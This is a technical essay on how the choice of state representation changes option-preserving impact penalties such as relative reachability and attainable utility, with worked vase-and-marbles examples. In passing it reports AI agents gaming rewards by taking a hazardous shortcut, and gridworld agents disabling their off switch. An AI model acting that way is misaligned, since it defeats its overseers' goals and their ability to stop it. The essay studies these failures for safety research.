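# How the Choice of State Representation Decides What Counts as an Option

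## States, representations and what an option is

Researchers in AI safety have proposed several ways to build an AI system that keeps options open while it does its job. Such a system avoids actions that would close off outcomes it, or the people around it, might later want, and it does this without a list of what anyone values. Each proposal uses a formula that scores a situation by how many outcomes or goals remain attainable from it. Before the formula can be applied, someone has to decide which outcomes count as separate options. For example, a vase at the left end of a shelf and the same vase at the right end could count as one outcome or two. This issue arises for relative reachability, attainable utility with random goals and empowerment, three measures that quantify options.

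### Why anyone would count options without knowing values

Designers often give a system the wrong goal and find out late. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a factory robot assistant that breaks expensive equipment because of an error in its reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour. The designers can correct the formula at once, but the equipment stays broken. The paper treats goal-setting as a game of many rounds, in which designers write a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers see what went wrong and write another. Nobody knows the right goal in the early rounds, but spilled paint hinders many goals that involve a clean floor, and a broken machine hinders production of everything it could have made. An agent that protects its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will therefore often protect its ability to pursue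 the right one.

The word "often" is necessary because the argument assumes that different goals tend to depend on the same things, and that the arbitrary goals concern whatever the right goal is about. If no goal on the list depends on whether a vase is whole or broken, preserving the ability to achieve every goal on the list does not protect the vase.

Wrong goals are still common. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four language models in the AI Safety Gridworlds, small environments where the reward the agent observes can differ from a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one environment, a shorter path runs through a hazardous region. All four models favored that path whether or not a supervisor was present, and GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward but 13.39 on the hidden score. The prompts did not state the task, so some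 of this could be confusion. To check, Çağatan and Zhao told one model the goal in a different environment, where the agent should complete laps of a track. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, but a second model reached 48.42 without being told the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the observed reward, the gap between observed reward and hidden score widened.

Practitioners report much the same outside toy settings such as gridworlds. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects anecdotes of agents that did what a task literally specified but not what was intended. It reports that most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions. Some of the cases depend on how the designers encoded the agent's observations, which is a choice of representation.

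Even a designer who made no mistakes would have to deal with people's preferences changing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that existing alignment techniques model human preferences with a single, static reward function, and that common practices of this kind can reward a system for influencing what people want. Tracking the changes instead requires knowing why a preference changed, according to *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), because a change that comes from fuller deliberation deserves weight and other changes may not. Because of this difficulty, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that an AI system protect people's capability to attain a wide variety of possible goals, rather than guess at their actual goals. Their working hypothesis is that this would make systems both safe and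 useful.

Listing everything that a system should leave alone is also laborious. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, imagine an agent that must get from one point to another quickly, with a vase in the shortest path. A designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, and another for each further thing the agent might damage. This can be enough in a narrow setting, but they doubt that it scales to complex and varied ones. Banning all irreversible acts also fails, because an agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs. They instead penalize the agent for putting states out of reach, and let a large enough task reward outweigh the penalty.

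### The Markov decision process

The usual setting for this work is the Markov decision process, or MDP, a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. It has five parts:

- a set of states S, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function p(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s;
- a reward function r(s, a), which attaches a number to each action in each state;
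- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards, so that a reward of 1 that arrives k steps later counts as γᵏ.

States are Markov if the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next, so that knowing the earlier history would not change them.

*Markov State Abstractions* (2021), a blog post about teaching agents to form their own states, uses the example of a robot whose goal is to go to bed. The robot is in the bedroom or the hallway, and the bedroom light is on or off, which makes four states. It can move between the rooms, flip the switch (from the hallway only) or sleep (in the bedroom only). Sleeping with the light off earns +1, sleeping with it on earns −1, and everything else earns 0. If the robot starts in the bedroom with the light on, the best plan is to move to the hallway, flip the switch, move back and sleep. The reward comes on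 the fourth action and is discounted three times, so with γ = 0.9 the plan is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, compared with −1 for sleeping immediately.

The robot's camera can produce a limitless number of different images of the two rooms, and the modeller created those four states by sorting the images into four groups. As Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) observe in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, anyone who models a real environment as an MDP has no access to the raw states of the world, and so always works with a representation of them, usually without saying so.

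### From microstates to features

Victoria Krakovna, lead author on the relative reachability work, describes the steps between the physical world and a planner's states as a chain of four levels, each a function of the one before it.

The microstate is the lowest level, a complete physical description of the world at one moment. It determines an observation, such as the grid of pixels from a camera. A state representation then sorts observations into groups that the planner treats as the same, and each group is a macrostate. For example, the macrostate "in the bedroom with the light on" covers every image that fits that description. The last level describes each macrostate by its features, separate variables whose values together identify it. In the bedtime problem, the features are the room and the light, with two values each. Krakovna places the option measures at the level of macrostates,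 so they can't distinguish situations that the earlier steps have merged.

A distinction lost at one level cannot come back at a later one. A contributor to *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a 2019 discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that this can be useful. If an agent cannot see air molecules, states that differ only in the positions of those molecules look the same to it, as they do to people, and it will not waste effort preserving each one. But the contributor adds that poisonous gas can also be hard to perceive, so limiting a machine's senses to the human level would discard some distinctions on which people's lives depend.

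### Finer and coarser descriptions

Splitting macrostates into smaller ones is refinement, and merging them into larger ones is coarsening. Vereecken and his co-authors give the exact condition. One representation φ₁ is finer than another, φ₂, if any two states that φ₁ treats as the same are also the same under φ₂:

φ₁(s) = φ₁(s′) implies φ₂(s) = φ₂(s′).

A description that distinguishes green vases from blue ones is finer than one that only records whether there is a vase. A designer who switches between these descriptions changes the number of macrostates without changing the room.

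In many pairs of descriptions, neither is finer than the other. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish dietary law, became an atheist, and still asks herself at lunchtime whether to have meat or dairy. Someone else looking in the same fridge might ask whether to have something spicy. Each question divides the possible lunches into two groups, the groups cut across each other, and the two people may well choose different lunches. A textbook puzzle specifies the options, but in open-ended planning, Aronowitz argues, the division into options and states often belongs to the agent more than to the environment. For humans, she also counts the division as part of valuing, since Masha's habits of sorting carry values that she has given up everywhere else.

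If that is right, a count of options over categories that people supplied already reflects some of those people's values. Aronowitz allows that for some artificial agents the states merely reflect a prior goal. She imagines three robots for the same hedge maze. One has to find its way out and can manage with a floor plan, one trims the hedges and has to represent their height, and one clears obstacles and has to represent their weight. Given the goal, a designer can work out which representation serves it best within an acceptable amount of computation. This method requires knowing the goal, so it is of little help to someone who wants to preserve options because the goal is unknown.

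Some theories of choice don't depend on how possibilities are divided. Aronowitz notes that in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the desirability of a coarse possibility is built up from the finer possibilities inside it, so dividing them differently changes nothing. A simple count of macrostates does depend on the division, because each macrostate adds one to the total whatever its size.

The dynamics of the world rule out some state representations. Suppose the sleepy robot's camera cannot make out the light switch, so the two hallway states merge into one. Moving from this merged state to the bedroom leads to a lit room or a dark one depending on what the robot did earlier, which violates the Markov condition. To know which room it will find, the robot has to remember its past or go and look. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the choice of what information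 to throw away the central question of the theory of state abstraction. Prediction is one test of whether a designer has thrown away too much.

### Two meanings of "option"

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, "option" is a technical term. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines an option by three components: the states in which it can start, the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that the agent follows while it runs, and the probability of stopping in each state. For example, a "leave the building" option could start in any room, follow a route to the exit and end on the pavement. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, explains that a higher-level policy can choose among both options and single actions.

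An option in the technical sense is a packaged course of action. In the debate about keeping options open, an option is an outcome that an agent could still bring about, and this report uses the word in that sense from here on. A robot that learns ten new routes to the same exit gains ten options in the technical sense, but no new outcomes if only the destination counts.

### A room with a vase and some marbles

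Take a room that holds a vase and three marbles, one red, one green and one blue. The vase is intact or broken, and breaking it is permanent. The marbles can lie in any of m arrangements that the state representation recognises. The robot in the room can move them from any arrangement to any other as often as it likes, until someone glues them to the floor, and then they stay where they are for good. Two conditions of the vase and m arrangements of the marbles make 2m macrostates. (Glue changes which of these the robot can still reach. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example does not treat "glued" and "loose" as further outcomes.)

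The robot has to carry a box across the room. At the start, the vase is intact and stands in one direct path, and the marbles are loose and lie in the other, where the robot would slip on them. It can walk through the vase and break it, or glue the marbles in place and walk over them. The two shortcuts take equally long, and the robot needs only one. Each permanently rules out some outcomes, and which loss is larger depends on the measure and on m.

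So what is m? Suppose the designer divides the floor into 100 equal squares, 50 in each half of the room, and lets marbles share a square. Some of the possible answers are:

| What the representation records about the marbles | m | Macrostates (2m) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 |
| How many of them lie in the left half of the room | 4 | 8 |
| How many lie in each of the 100 squares, whatever their colour | 171,700 | 343,400 |
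| Which of the 100 squares each coloured marble is in | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| The same, with every square cut into four | 64,000,000 | 128,000,000 |

Each row refines the one above it. The marbles, the floor and the robot's arms are the same in all five rows, so m is a property of the description, not of the room. Measuring the room more carefully would not determine m, because the squares can always be made smaller.

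The Markov condition does not settle it either, because all five descriptions predict their own next states equally well. Merging the two hallway states went wrong because the merged state left out information that affected what came next. Here the robot can put loose marbles into any recognised arrangement it chooses, so the detail in a finer row of the table would not help predict the result of that action in a coarser row.

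The vase's factor of 2, like m, depends on the choice of representation. A restorer might split "broken" into thousands of macrostates according to how the pieces fell. If a designer left the vase out of the features, the room would have only m macrostates, and they wouldn't distinguish an intact vase from a broken one.

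## Relative reachability: counting the states still within reach

One way to discourage an agent from closing off options is to penalise it whenever it can no longer return to its starting state. This goes wrong when a task requires something irreversible. A cooking robot that has cracked an egg can never return to a full box of eggs, so it has already incurred the whole penalty, and smashing the crockery as well adds no further penalty. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, called this a "what the hell effect". She proposed looking at every state the agent could have reached and penalising the agent for each one that its actions put further away.

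### Building the penalty

The calculation starts with how easily an agent can get from one state to another. (A state here is a macrostate.) If an agent in state x follows some policy and takes N steps to arrive at state s, the reachability of s from x is

R(x; s) = max over policies of E[γᴺ],

where E stands for the average over chance events and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the state the agent is already in has a reachability of 1, a state three steps away has 0.73, and a state it can never get to has 0. Discounting matters for damage that someone could repair. If mending a vase takes time, the states with an intact vase are further away than before, though not out of reach. As γ approaches 1, time stops mattering and R becomes the highest probability of ever arriving at s. Krakovna and colleagues call this undiscounted reachability. Where actions have certain results, it is 1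 for a state the agent can reach and 0 for any other.

The next step compares the agent's actual state x with a baseline state b, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. For each state s, the formula subtracts R(x; s) from R(b; s). A positive result means that the agent has made s harder to reach. A negative result means that s has become easier to reach, and the formula replaces it with zero, a step known as truncation. Averaging over all the states gives the penalty:

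d(x; b) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β times d. The designer sets β, which fixes how heavily the penalty counts against the task.

Krakovna and colleagues consider an agent that can break two vases. There are four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Relative to a baseline in which both are intact, breaking the first vase makes two of the four states unreachable, for a penalty of 1/2. Breaking the second as well raises the penalty to 3/4, so the agent still has some incentive to spare the second vase after breaking the first.

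The same case shows what truncation does. Suppose the second vase would have broken anyway, and the agent saves it but breaks the first. The agent can no longer reach the state where only the second vase is broken, but it can now reach the state where only the first is broken. The penalty is 1/4, because truncation ignores the gain. Without truncation, the gain would cancel the loss, and the agent could break one vase without penalty by saving the other.

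However, truncation can lead an agent to disable its off switch. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of a post on DeepMind's safety research blog, describes an environment where such a switch can stop the agent before it reaches its goal. Agents penalized only for losses of reachability disabled the switch. Agents penalized for both losses and gains left it alone, but penalizing gains can also discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

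The formula depends on the state representation through the factor 1/|S|, which gives every state an equal share of the average, whether the state differs from its neighbours by an intact vase or by a marble a centimetre further left. If a designer splits one state into ten, whatever that state described gets ten shares instead of one. An early version of the paper summed the losses without dividing by |S|, which makes the penalty larger but doesn't change the ratio between any two losses.

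### Scoring the room

The room with the vase and the marbles has 2m states, and the robot can reach all of them before it takes either shortcut. Nothing in the room changes unless the robot acts, so the baseline is the room as it stands. The figures below use undiscounted reachability.

Breaking the vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach. There are m of these, one for each arrangement of the marbles, so the loss is m/2m, or 1/2, whatever m is. Gluing the marbles leaves only two states within reach, the current arrangement with the vase intact and with it broken, so the loss is (2m − 2)/2m, or (m − 1)/m.

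| m | Loss from breaking the vase | Loss from gluing the marbles | Shortcut with the smaller penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Glue |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Break |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Break |
| 171,700 | 0.5 | 0.999994 | Break |

The shortcuts are equally long, so the robot's choice depends only on the penalty. The robot glues the marbles down if the designer records nothing about them, but breaks the vase if the designer records how many marbles lie in the left half of the room, which makes m equal to 4. Adding a little information about the marbles alone therefore changes what happens to the vase.

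Discounting does not prevent this reversal. Suppose that breaking the vase takes one step and moving the marbles into any other arrangement takes nine. Gluing then receives a larger penalty than breaking whenever (m − 1)γ¹⁰ is greater than 1. This happens when m is at least 3 for γ = 0.99, as without discounting, and when m is at least 4 for γ = 0.9.

The designer may not get to choose m at all. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) discuss the advice that designers should avoid overly fine features. They point out that an advanced system might benefit from changing its own features to better predict the consequences of its actions, and its designers would then have no control over how fine the states are. In the room, a robot that first ignored the marbles and later learned to count them would switch from gluing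 them to breaking the vase, with no change to its reward function.

### Different ways to be broken

So far "broken" has been a single condition of the vase. Suppose instead that the representation distinguishes n patterns of shards, and that the robot could have produced any of them by striking the vase differently. The vase now has n + 1 conditions, and once it is broken the robot can reach only one of them. The loss rises from 1/2 to n/(n + 1).

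With nine patterns, the loss is 0.9, of which 0.1 comes from losing the intact vase and 0.8 from losing the eight other ways it could have broken. With 999 patterns, the loss is 0.999, and the intact vase contributes only 0.001, so almost all of this large penalty is unrelated to why anyone would want to protect a vase.

The comparison with gluing now depends on two arbitrary numbers. Breaking the vase carries a penalty of 1 − 1/(n + 1), and gluing the marbles carries a penalty of 1 − 1/m. The robot therefore spares whichever object has more recognised conditions. A designer could protect the vase by describing its shards in great detail, but the protection would disappear if someone described the marbles in even greater detail.

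Those figures are for a robot that controls how the vase breaks. If the shards fall at random, with all n patterns equally likely, the highest probability of reaching any particular pattern from the start is only 1/n. Each pattern that did not occur then adds a loss of 1/n instead of 1. The penalty becomes (2n − 1)/(n(n + 1)), which is about 0.19 for nine patterns and 0.002 for 999. Dividing the broken state into more patterns therefore moves the penalty towards its maximum if the robot can control the break and towards zero if it can't, even though the owner ends up with one broken vase in both cases.

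### One broken vase or fifty

Krakovna and colleagues object to a simple reversibility test partly because it penalises an agent equally for breaking one vase or a hundred. They want a penalty that grows with each further irreversible effect. The relative reachability penalty grows this way with two or more vases, but how fast it grows depends on the representation.

A designer could represent a room of 100 vases by tracking each vase separately, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ states, or by recording only how many are intact, which gives 101. In the first representation, each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so breaking k vases makes a fraction 1 − 1/2ᵏ of all states unreachable. In the second, each broken vase rules out only the highest remaining count, so the fraction is k/101.

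| Vases broken | Loss if each vase is tracked separately | Loss if only the number intact is tracked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0099 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.0198 |
| 10 | 0.9990 | 0.0990 |
| 50 | Less than 10⁻¹⁵ below 1 | 0.4950 |

Breaking fifty vases is fifty times as bad as breaking one under the simple count, but not quite twice as bad under separate tracking. The first vase then adds slightly more to the penalty than the other ninety-nine combined. Once ten are broken, the remaining ninety together account for less than a thousandth of the penalty, which brings back much of the problem the measure was meant to solve.

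Raising β does not help much. Suppose that walking round a vase loses the agent 1 unit of reward and that each breakage is penalized once. β must exceed 2,048 to protect the eleventh vase under separate tracking. The penalty for breaking the first vase is then more than 1,024, so the agent would give up a task worth 1,000 units of reward rather than break one vase.

Counting the intact vases is reasonable for a warehouse of identical ones. If the vases are heirlooms, it matters which ones survive, so tracking each one separately makes more sense. But even the owner of the heirlooms probably wouldn't value them the way the formula does.

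### The gridworld tests

Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in three small gridworlds. They used a simple learning agent that keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state.

- In Box, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it is stuck for good. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, and the agent can still move it afterwards.
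- In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it. The agent has an unrelated goal and should leave the dish alone.
- In Vase, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt, and should not put it back.

The tests compared three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since then. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did up to the previous step and then done nothing. Relative reachability had these results, according to *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*:

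| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Inaction | Passes | Passes without discounting, fails with it | Passes |
| Stepwise inaction | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The starting-state baseline fails in Sushi because the dish was uneaten at the start. States with an uneaten dish count as options to preserve, so the agent takes the person's food off the belt. The inaction baseline avoids this because the person would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

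In Vase, though, the vase breaks if the agent does nothing. An agent that has rescued the vase needs a few extra steps to reach the states in which it is broken, and with discounting this counts as a small loss. To avoid this loss, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Without discounting, rescuing the vase causes no loss, because the agent can still reach the states in which it is broken.

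In Box, the simpler penalty for making the baseline state unreachable failed under every baseline. Moving the box in any direction leaves the agent on the other side of it, so the agent and the box can't both return to their starting positions. The simpler penalty is therefore the same for the safe route and the short route, which pushes the box into a corner. Relative reachability penalizes the short route more because it counts all the states, and a box in the corner rules out every state in which it is anywhere else. In the first version of the experiments, which averaged results over five runs, the safe route had a hidden safety score of 43 and the short route 35. The agent with relative reachability scored 43 for values of β between 0.05 and 2.

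Stepwise inaction passes all three tests, but Krakovna no longer favours it. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, she gave the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. The open door then becomes the default, so the agent would incur a penalty for closing it behind itself. She has also lost some confidence in the Vase test, because its reward function rewards rescuing the vase but doesn't penalise breaking it afterwards. Lindner and colleagues add that doing nothing is not always safe, for example in a car on a motorway, and conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

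All of these tests hold the representation fixed. A state in the gridworlds is, in effect, the position of the agent and the position of one object, always the one the test is about, on a grid the designers drew. There are no marbles to reduce the vase's share of the average, and a broken vase has no shards to tell apart. The results are therefore good evidence about baselines and about the advantage of counting all the states over checking only one, but they don't show what would happen if the same rooms were described in more detail.

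### Weights, distances and representative states

Krakovna and colleagues recognise that people often value the reachability of some states much more than others. They suggest multiplying each state's loss by a weight wₛ, which a system could learn from human feedback. Lindner and colleagues use the example of a chemical plant to illustrate why some judgment about what matters is necessary. If the plant's controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases, it would choose a reaction that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces a large amount of oxygen.

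Weights can correct the shard problem, but only if they reflect what people care about. Suppose a designer tries to be neutral by giving half the total weight to the intact vase and dividing the other half equally among nine shard patterns. Breaking the vase then loses 1/2 for the intact vase and 4/9 for the eight patterns that did not occur, for a total of about 0.94, which is higher than the 0.9 under equal weights. To make the penalty reflect the loss of the intact vase, the designer has to give the shard patterns weights close to zero, which requires knowing that nobody minds how the pieces lie.

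The paper also has a variant for large state spaces, where an agent might be unable to reach a given state but could reach a similar one. This variant uses a distance δ between states and gives the agent partial credit, e^−δ, for getting close. If all nine shard patterns are at distance zero from one another and very far from the intact vase, reaching any pattern counts as reaching them all. The agent then loses only the intact vase by breaking it, and the penalty is only 0.1, because the intact vase is one of ten conditions. Combining this distance with the half-and-half weights brings the penalty back to 1/2, but the designer has then recreated by hand the original representation, in which "broken" was one state.

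A third suggestion, from Krakovna and colleagues, is to compute the penalty over a set of representative states, since an agent in a realistic environment will not know every state. The amount of computation is another obstacle. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) points out that the work of naively estimating every reachability grows with the square of the number of states. With a million marble arrangements, the small room has two million states and four trillion pairs of states.

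The designer again has to choose which states are representative. A random sample of a hundred from the two million would reproduce the earlier result almost exactly. About half of the sampled states would have an intact vase, and probably none would have the marbles in their current positions, so the penalty would be about 0.5 for breaking the vase and about 1 for gluing the marbles. The designer could instead pick four states by hand, one for each combination of an intact or broken vase and marbles in or out of the way. Both shortcuts would then have a penalty of 0.5. The second sample is smaller and more sensible, but only because the designer has decided which differences between marble arrangements matter.

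Krakovna accepts the general point, and told AXRP that a useful impact measure probably has to make some reference to human values. Preferences could come in through the weights, the representation or both. She would make the representation as coarse as possible while still capturing differences in what people value, and thought it plausible that this would make separate weights unnecessary. She also raised the objection that bringing in preferences might be no easier than learning human values in general. She was unsure how to answer it, but suggested that an explicit penalty for side effects might make the system's reward function easier for people to interpret.

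For AI agents that operate software, some researchers now skip counting reachable states. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) cites relative reachability as a precedent for how it handles tool calls, the requests an agent sends to outside programs. It uses a shared vocabulary of reversibility classes and a registry of declarations about what each tool does. A fixed procedure classifies each call from those declarations without consulting a model, though writing and reviewing the declarations still takes judgment.

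## Attainable utility: random goals defined over a chosen set of states

Relative reachability protects an agent's access to states, while attainable utility preservation (AUP) protects its ability to pursue a list of goals. Turner and colleagues, who used the factory robot to argue for keeping options open, generated these goals at random, and their agents still avoided nearly all the damage they were tested for. Generating a random goal requires first choosing a set of states, and that choice can reflect someone's opinion about what matters.

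### The AUP penalty

Each goal on the list is an auxiliary reward function, which the agent never pursues and uses only to check whether it still could. The Q-value Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect under auxiliary function Rᵢ if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible for Rᵢ. AUP compares this with doing nothing for one step, written ∅, and adds up the differences:

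PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

It then divides by the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals,

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

and subtracts the result from the task reward R:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

The designer sets λ, which does the same job as β in relative reachability.

The absolute value makes gains count as well as losses. The agent therefore also incurs a penalty for avoiding shutdown, because staying on would leave it better able to pursue almost every goal.

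The scaling term makes the units irrelevant, because doubling every auxiliary reward doubles both PENALTY and SCALE and leaves their ratio the same. Scaling also limits how large λ can be. In most of the gridworlds that Turner and colleagues used, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, and the episode then ends. The agent can then earn nothing on any auxiliary function, so PENALTY equals SCALE and the agent receives 1 − λ. If λ is greater than 1, the agent never goes to the goal.

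Relative reachability is a special case of this scheme that counts only decreases. It has one goal for each state, defined by an auxiliary function with a reward of 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else.

### Random over which states?

For the gridworlds, Turner and colleagues created an auxiliary reward function by drawing a separate number between 0 and 1 for each state, with every value equally likely.

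In the room with the vase and the marbles, the result depends on how the designer describes the marbles. If the description leaves them out, a random goal consists of two numbers, one for an intact vase and one for a broken vase. The two numbers differ by 1/3 on average, so a typical random goal depends heavily on whether the vase is broken.

If the description records how many marbles lie in each of the 100 squares, a random goal assigns rewards to 343,400 states, half of them with an intact vase. The average rewards for the intact and broken states are both very close to 1/2 and typically differ by less than 0.001, so on average the vase's condition makes almost no difference to the reward. The highest reward goes to one exact combination, such as a broken vase with two marbles in square 17 and one in square 60.

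Both procedures are "uniformly random", and nothing about the room makes either one correct. The problem comes from drawing new goals for the new states. Splitting the states would do no harm if the designer fixed the goals first and translated them into the finer description.

### How the marbles dilute the vase

The size of the effect is easy to calculate if the robot can move freely between reachable states, can stay in any of them, and discounts so little that travel time hardly matters. Its best plan for any auxiliary function is then to go to the reachable state with the highest reward and stay there.

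Take m = 2, with marble arrangements A and B. The robot starts with an intact vase and the marbles in A. Two random goals might look like this:

| | Intact, A | Intact, B | Broken, A | Broken, B | Loss from breaking the vase | Loss from gluing the marbles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Goal 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

Before the robot acts, the best rewards within reach are 0.9 and 0.8, which sum to 1.7. The scaled penalty is 0.3/1.7, or 0.18, for breaking the vase and 0.4/1.7, or 0.24, for gluing the marbles. Goal 2 gives its highest reward to a state with a broken vase. Half of all random goals do the same, and for those goals breaking the vase loses nothing.

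Averaging over many random goals requires one fact about uniform draws. The chance that k draws all fall below x is xᵏ, and it follows that the highest of them averages k/(k + 1). The robot can reach 2m states at the start, m states after breaking the vase and two states after gluing the marbles. The best reward within reach therefore averages 2m/(2m + 1) at the start, m/(m + 1) after breaking and 2/3 after gluing. The scaled penalties are the proportions lost:

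- breaking the vase: 1 − [m/(m + 1)] / [2m/(2m + 1)] = 1/(2(m + 1));
- gluing the marbles: 1 − [2/3] / [2m/(2m + 1)] = (m − 1)/(3m).

| m | Penalty for breaking the vase | Penalty for gluing the marbles | Shortcut with the smaller penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | Glue |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.167 | Tie |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | Break |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.3 | Break |
| 171,700 | 0.000003 | 0.333 | Break |

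The robot makes the same choice in every row as it does under relative reachability. But relative reachability always assigns a loss of 1/2 to the broken vase, while the attainable utility penalty shrinks towards zero as the description of the marbles becomes finer. The best of 343,400 random numbers is hardly better than the best of 171,700, so a robot that can no longer reach half the states still does almost as well on almost any random goal.

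This difference matters when the robot has a harmless alternative. Suppose a third route damages nothing but reduces the robot's reward by 0.1, and λ is 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments. With m = 2, the penalty for either shortcut is 0.11, so the robot takes the harmless route. With m = 4, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.067, so the robot breaks it. Under relative reachability with the same weight, the penalty for breaking the vase would be 0.335 regardless of m, and the robot would take the harmless route whenever m is at least 2.

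Raising λ does not help much. With 171,700 arrangements, λ would have to exceed 34,000 to protect the vase, but any λ above 1 stops the robot from finishing a task where reaching the goal ends the episode and gives a reward of 1.

Describing the vase in more detail doesn't help much either. If the robot could produce any of n patterns of shards, the penalty for breaking the vase becomes n/((n + 1)(m + 1)), which never exceeds 1/(m + 1). The penalty for gluing the marbles becomes (m − 1)/((n + 2)m). As under relative reachability, the robot spares whichever object has more recognised conditions. But with 999 shard patterns and 1,000 marble arrangements, both penalties are about 0.001, compared with 0.999 under relative reachability. As the description of everything becomes finer, AUP with independent random rewards gives almost no penalty for either kind of damage, while relative reachability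 penalises both as nearly total losses.

Heavier discounting would reduce the dilution, because arrangements that take a long time to reach would add less to what the robot can attain. But Turner and colleagues found that when γ was low, the agent incurred a substantial penalty just for moving, since its Q-values depended mostly on its immediate surroundings.

### Rewards that add up over features

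Random rewards don't have to be independent across states. A designer could draw one number for each condition of the vase and one for each arrangement of the marbles, and make each state's reward the sum of its two numbers. Every goal then has a part that depends only on the vase.

Breaking the vase now lowers the best attainable reward by 2/3 − 1/2, or 1/6, whatever m is. Gluing the marbles lowers it by m/(m + 1) − 1/2. The scaling term still depends slightly on m, so the scaled penalty for the vase falls from 0.14 when m is 1 toward a limit of 0.1 as m grows.

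The penalty now depends on which features the designer lists. The rows below all describe a room where each of the three marbles can be in any of 100 squares:

| Features that receive random rewards | Penalty for breaking the vase | Penalty for gluing the marbles |
|---|---|---|
| Vase; arrangement of all three marbles as one feature | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Vase; position of each marble as a separate feature | 0.05 | 0.40 |
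| Position of each marble only | 0 | 0.50 |

The first two rows distinguish the same million arrangements, but listing the marbles one by one halves the penalty for the vase because each marble adds to the scaling term. With a hundred marbles listed separately, the penalty would be about 0.0017, whereas independent rewards would make it practically zero because the marbles would have 100¹⁰⁰ arrangements. Additive rewards dilute the penalty in proportion to the number of other things on the list, not the number of their combinations.

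This makes them a much better choice for protecting vases. But the designer has to know that a vase is a single object that can be intact or broken, which is much of the knowledge that random goals were meant to make unnecessary.

### Five small gridworlds

The evidence for AUP began in 2019 with five gridworlds. In four of them, the agent could complete its task with or without a particular side effect. In the fifth, it could reach its goal only by disabling its off switch, so the best outcome was to leave the task unfinished. A side effect cost 2 points on a score that the agent did not see. The results below are for a version of AUP that plans nine steps ahead, and for relative reachability with the inaction baseline:

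| What the agent should avoid | AUP | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person who is pacing about | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its off switch | Passes | Fails |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt | Passes | Fails |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes |

The default was thirty random reward functions, but five were enough. Turner and colleagues argue that if the best attainable scores on different reward functions were unrelated, a designer would have to draw a huge number of functions before one resembled an instruction to avoid side effects. They take the success with five as a sign that these scores rise and fall together.

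This is fair evidence about the gridworlds, which had only dozens of states, but they were an easy setting for random goals. The state recorded little besides the positions of the agent and the object in danger, so little could dilute the penalty. Except in the world with the off switch, avoiding damage also reduced the agent's reward only slightly. With the default γ of 0.996, reaching the goal one step later lowers the reward by about 0.004, and with λ at 0.67, a scaled penalty of 0.006 is enough to outweigh that loss. In the room with the vase, the penalty would be large enough to justify a one-step detour for any m from 2 to about 80, but not for the 171,700 arrangements of a finer description.

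Relative reachability's two failures in the table are weak evidence about the choice of goals. Turner and colleagues attribute the failures to its baseline and to the fact that it ignores gains. They expect it would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and treated gains as AUP does.

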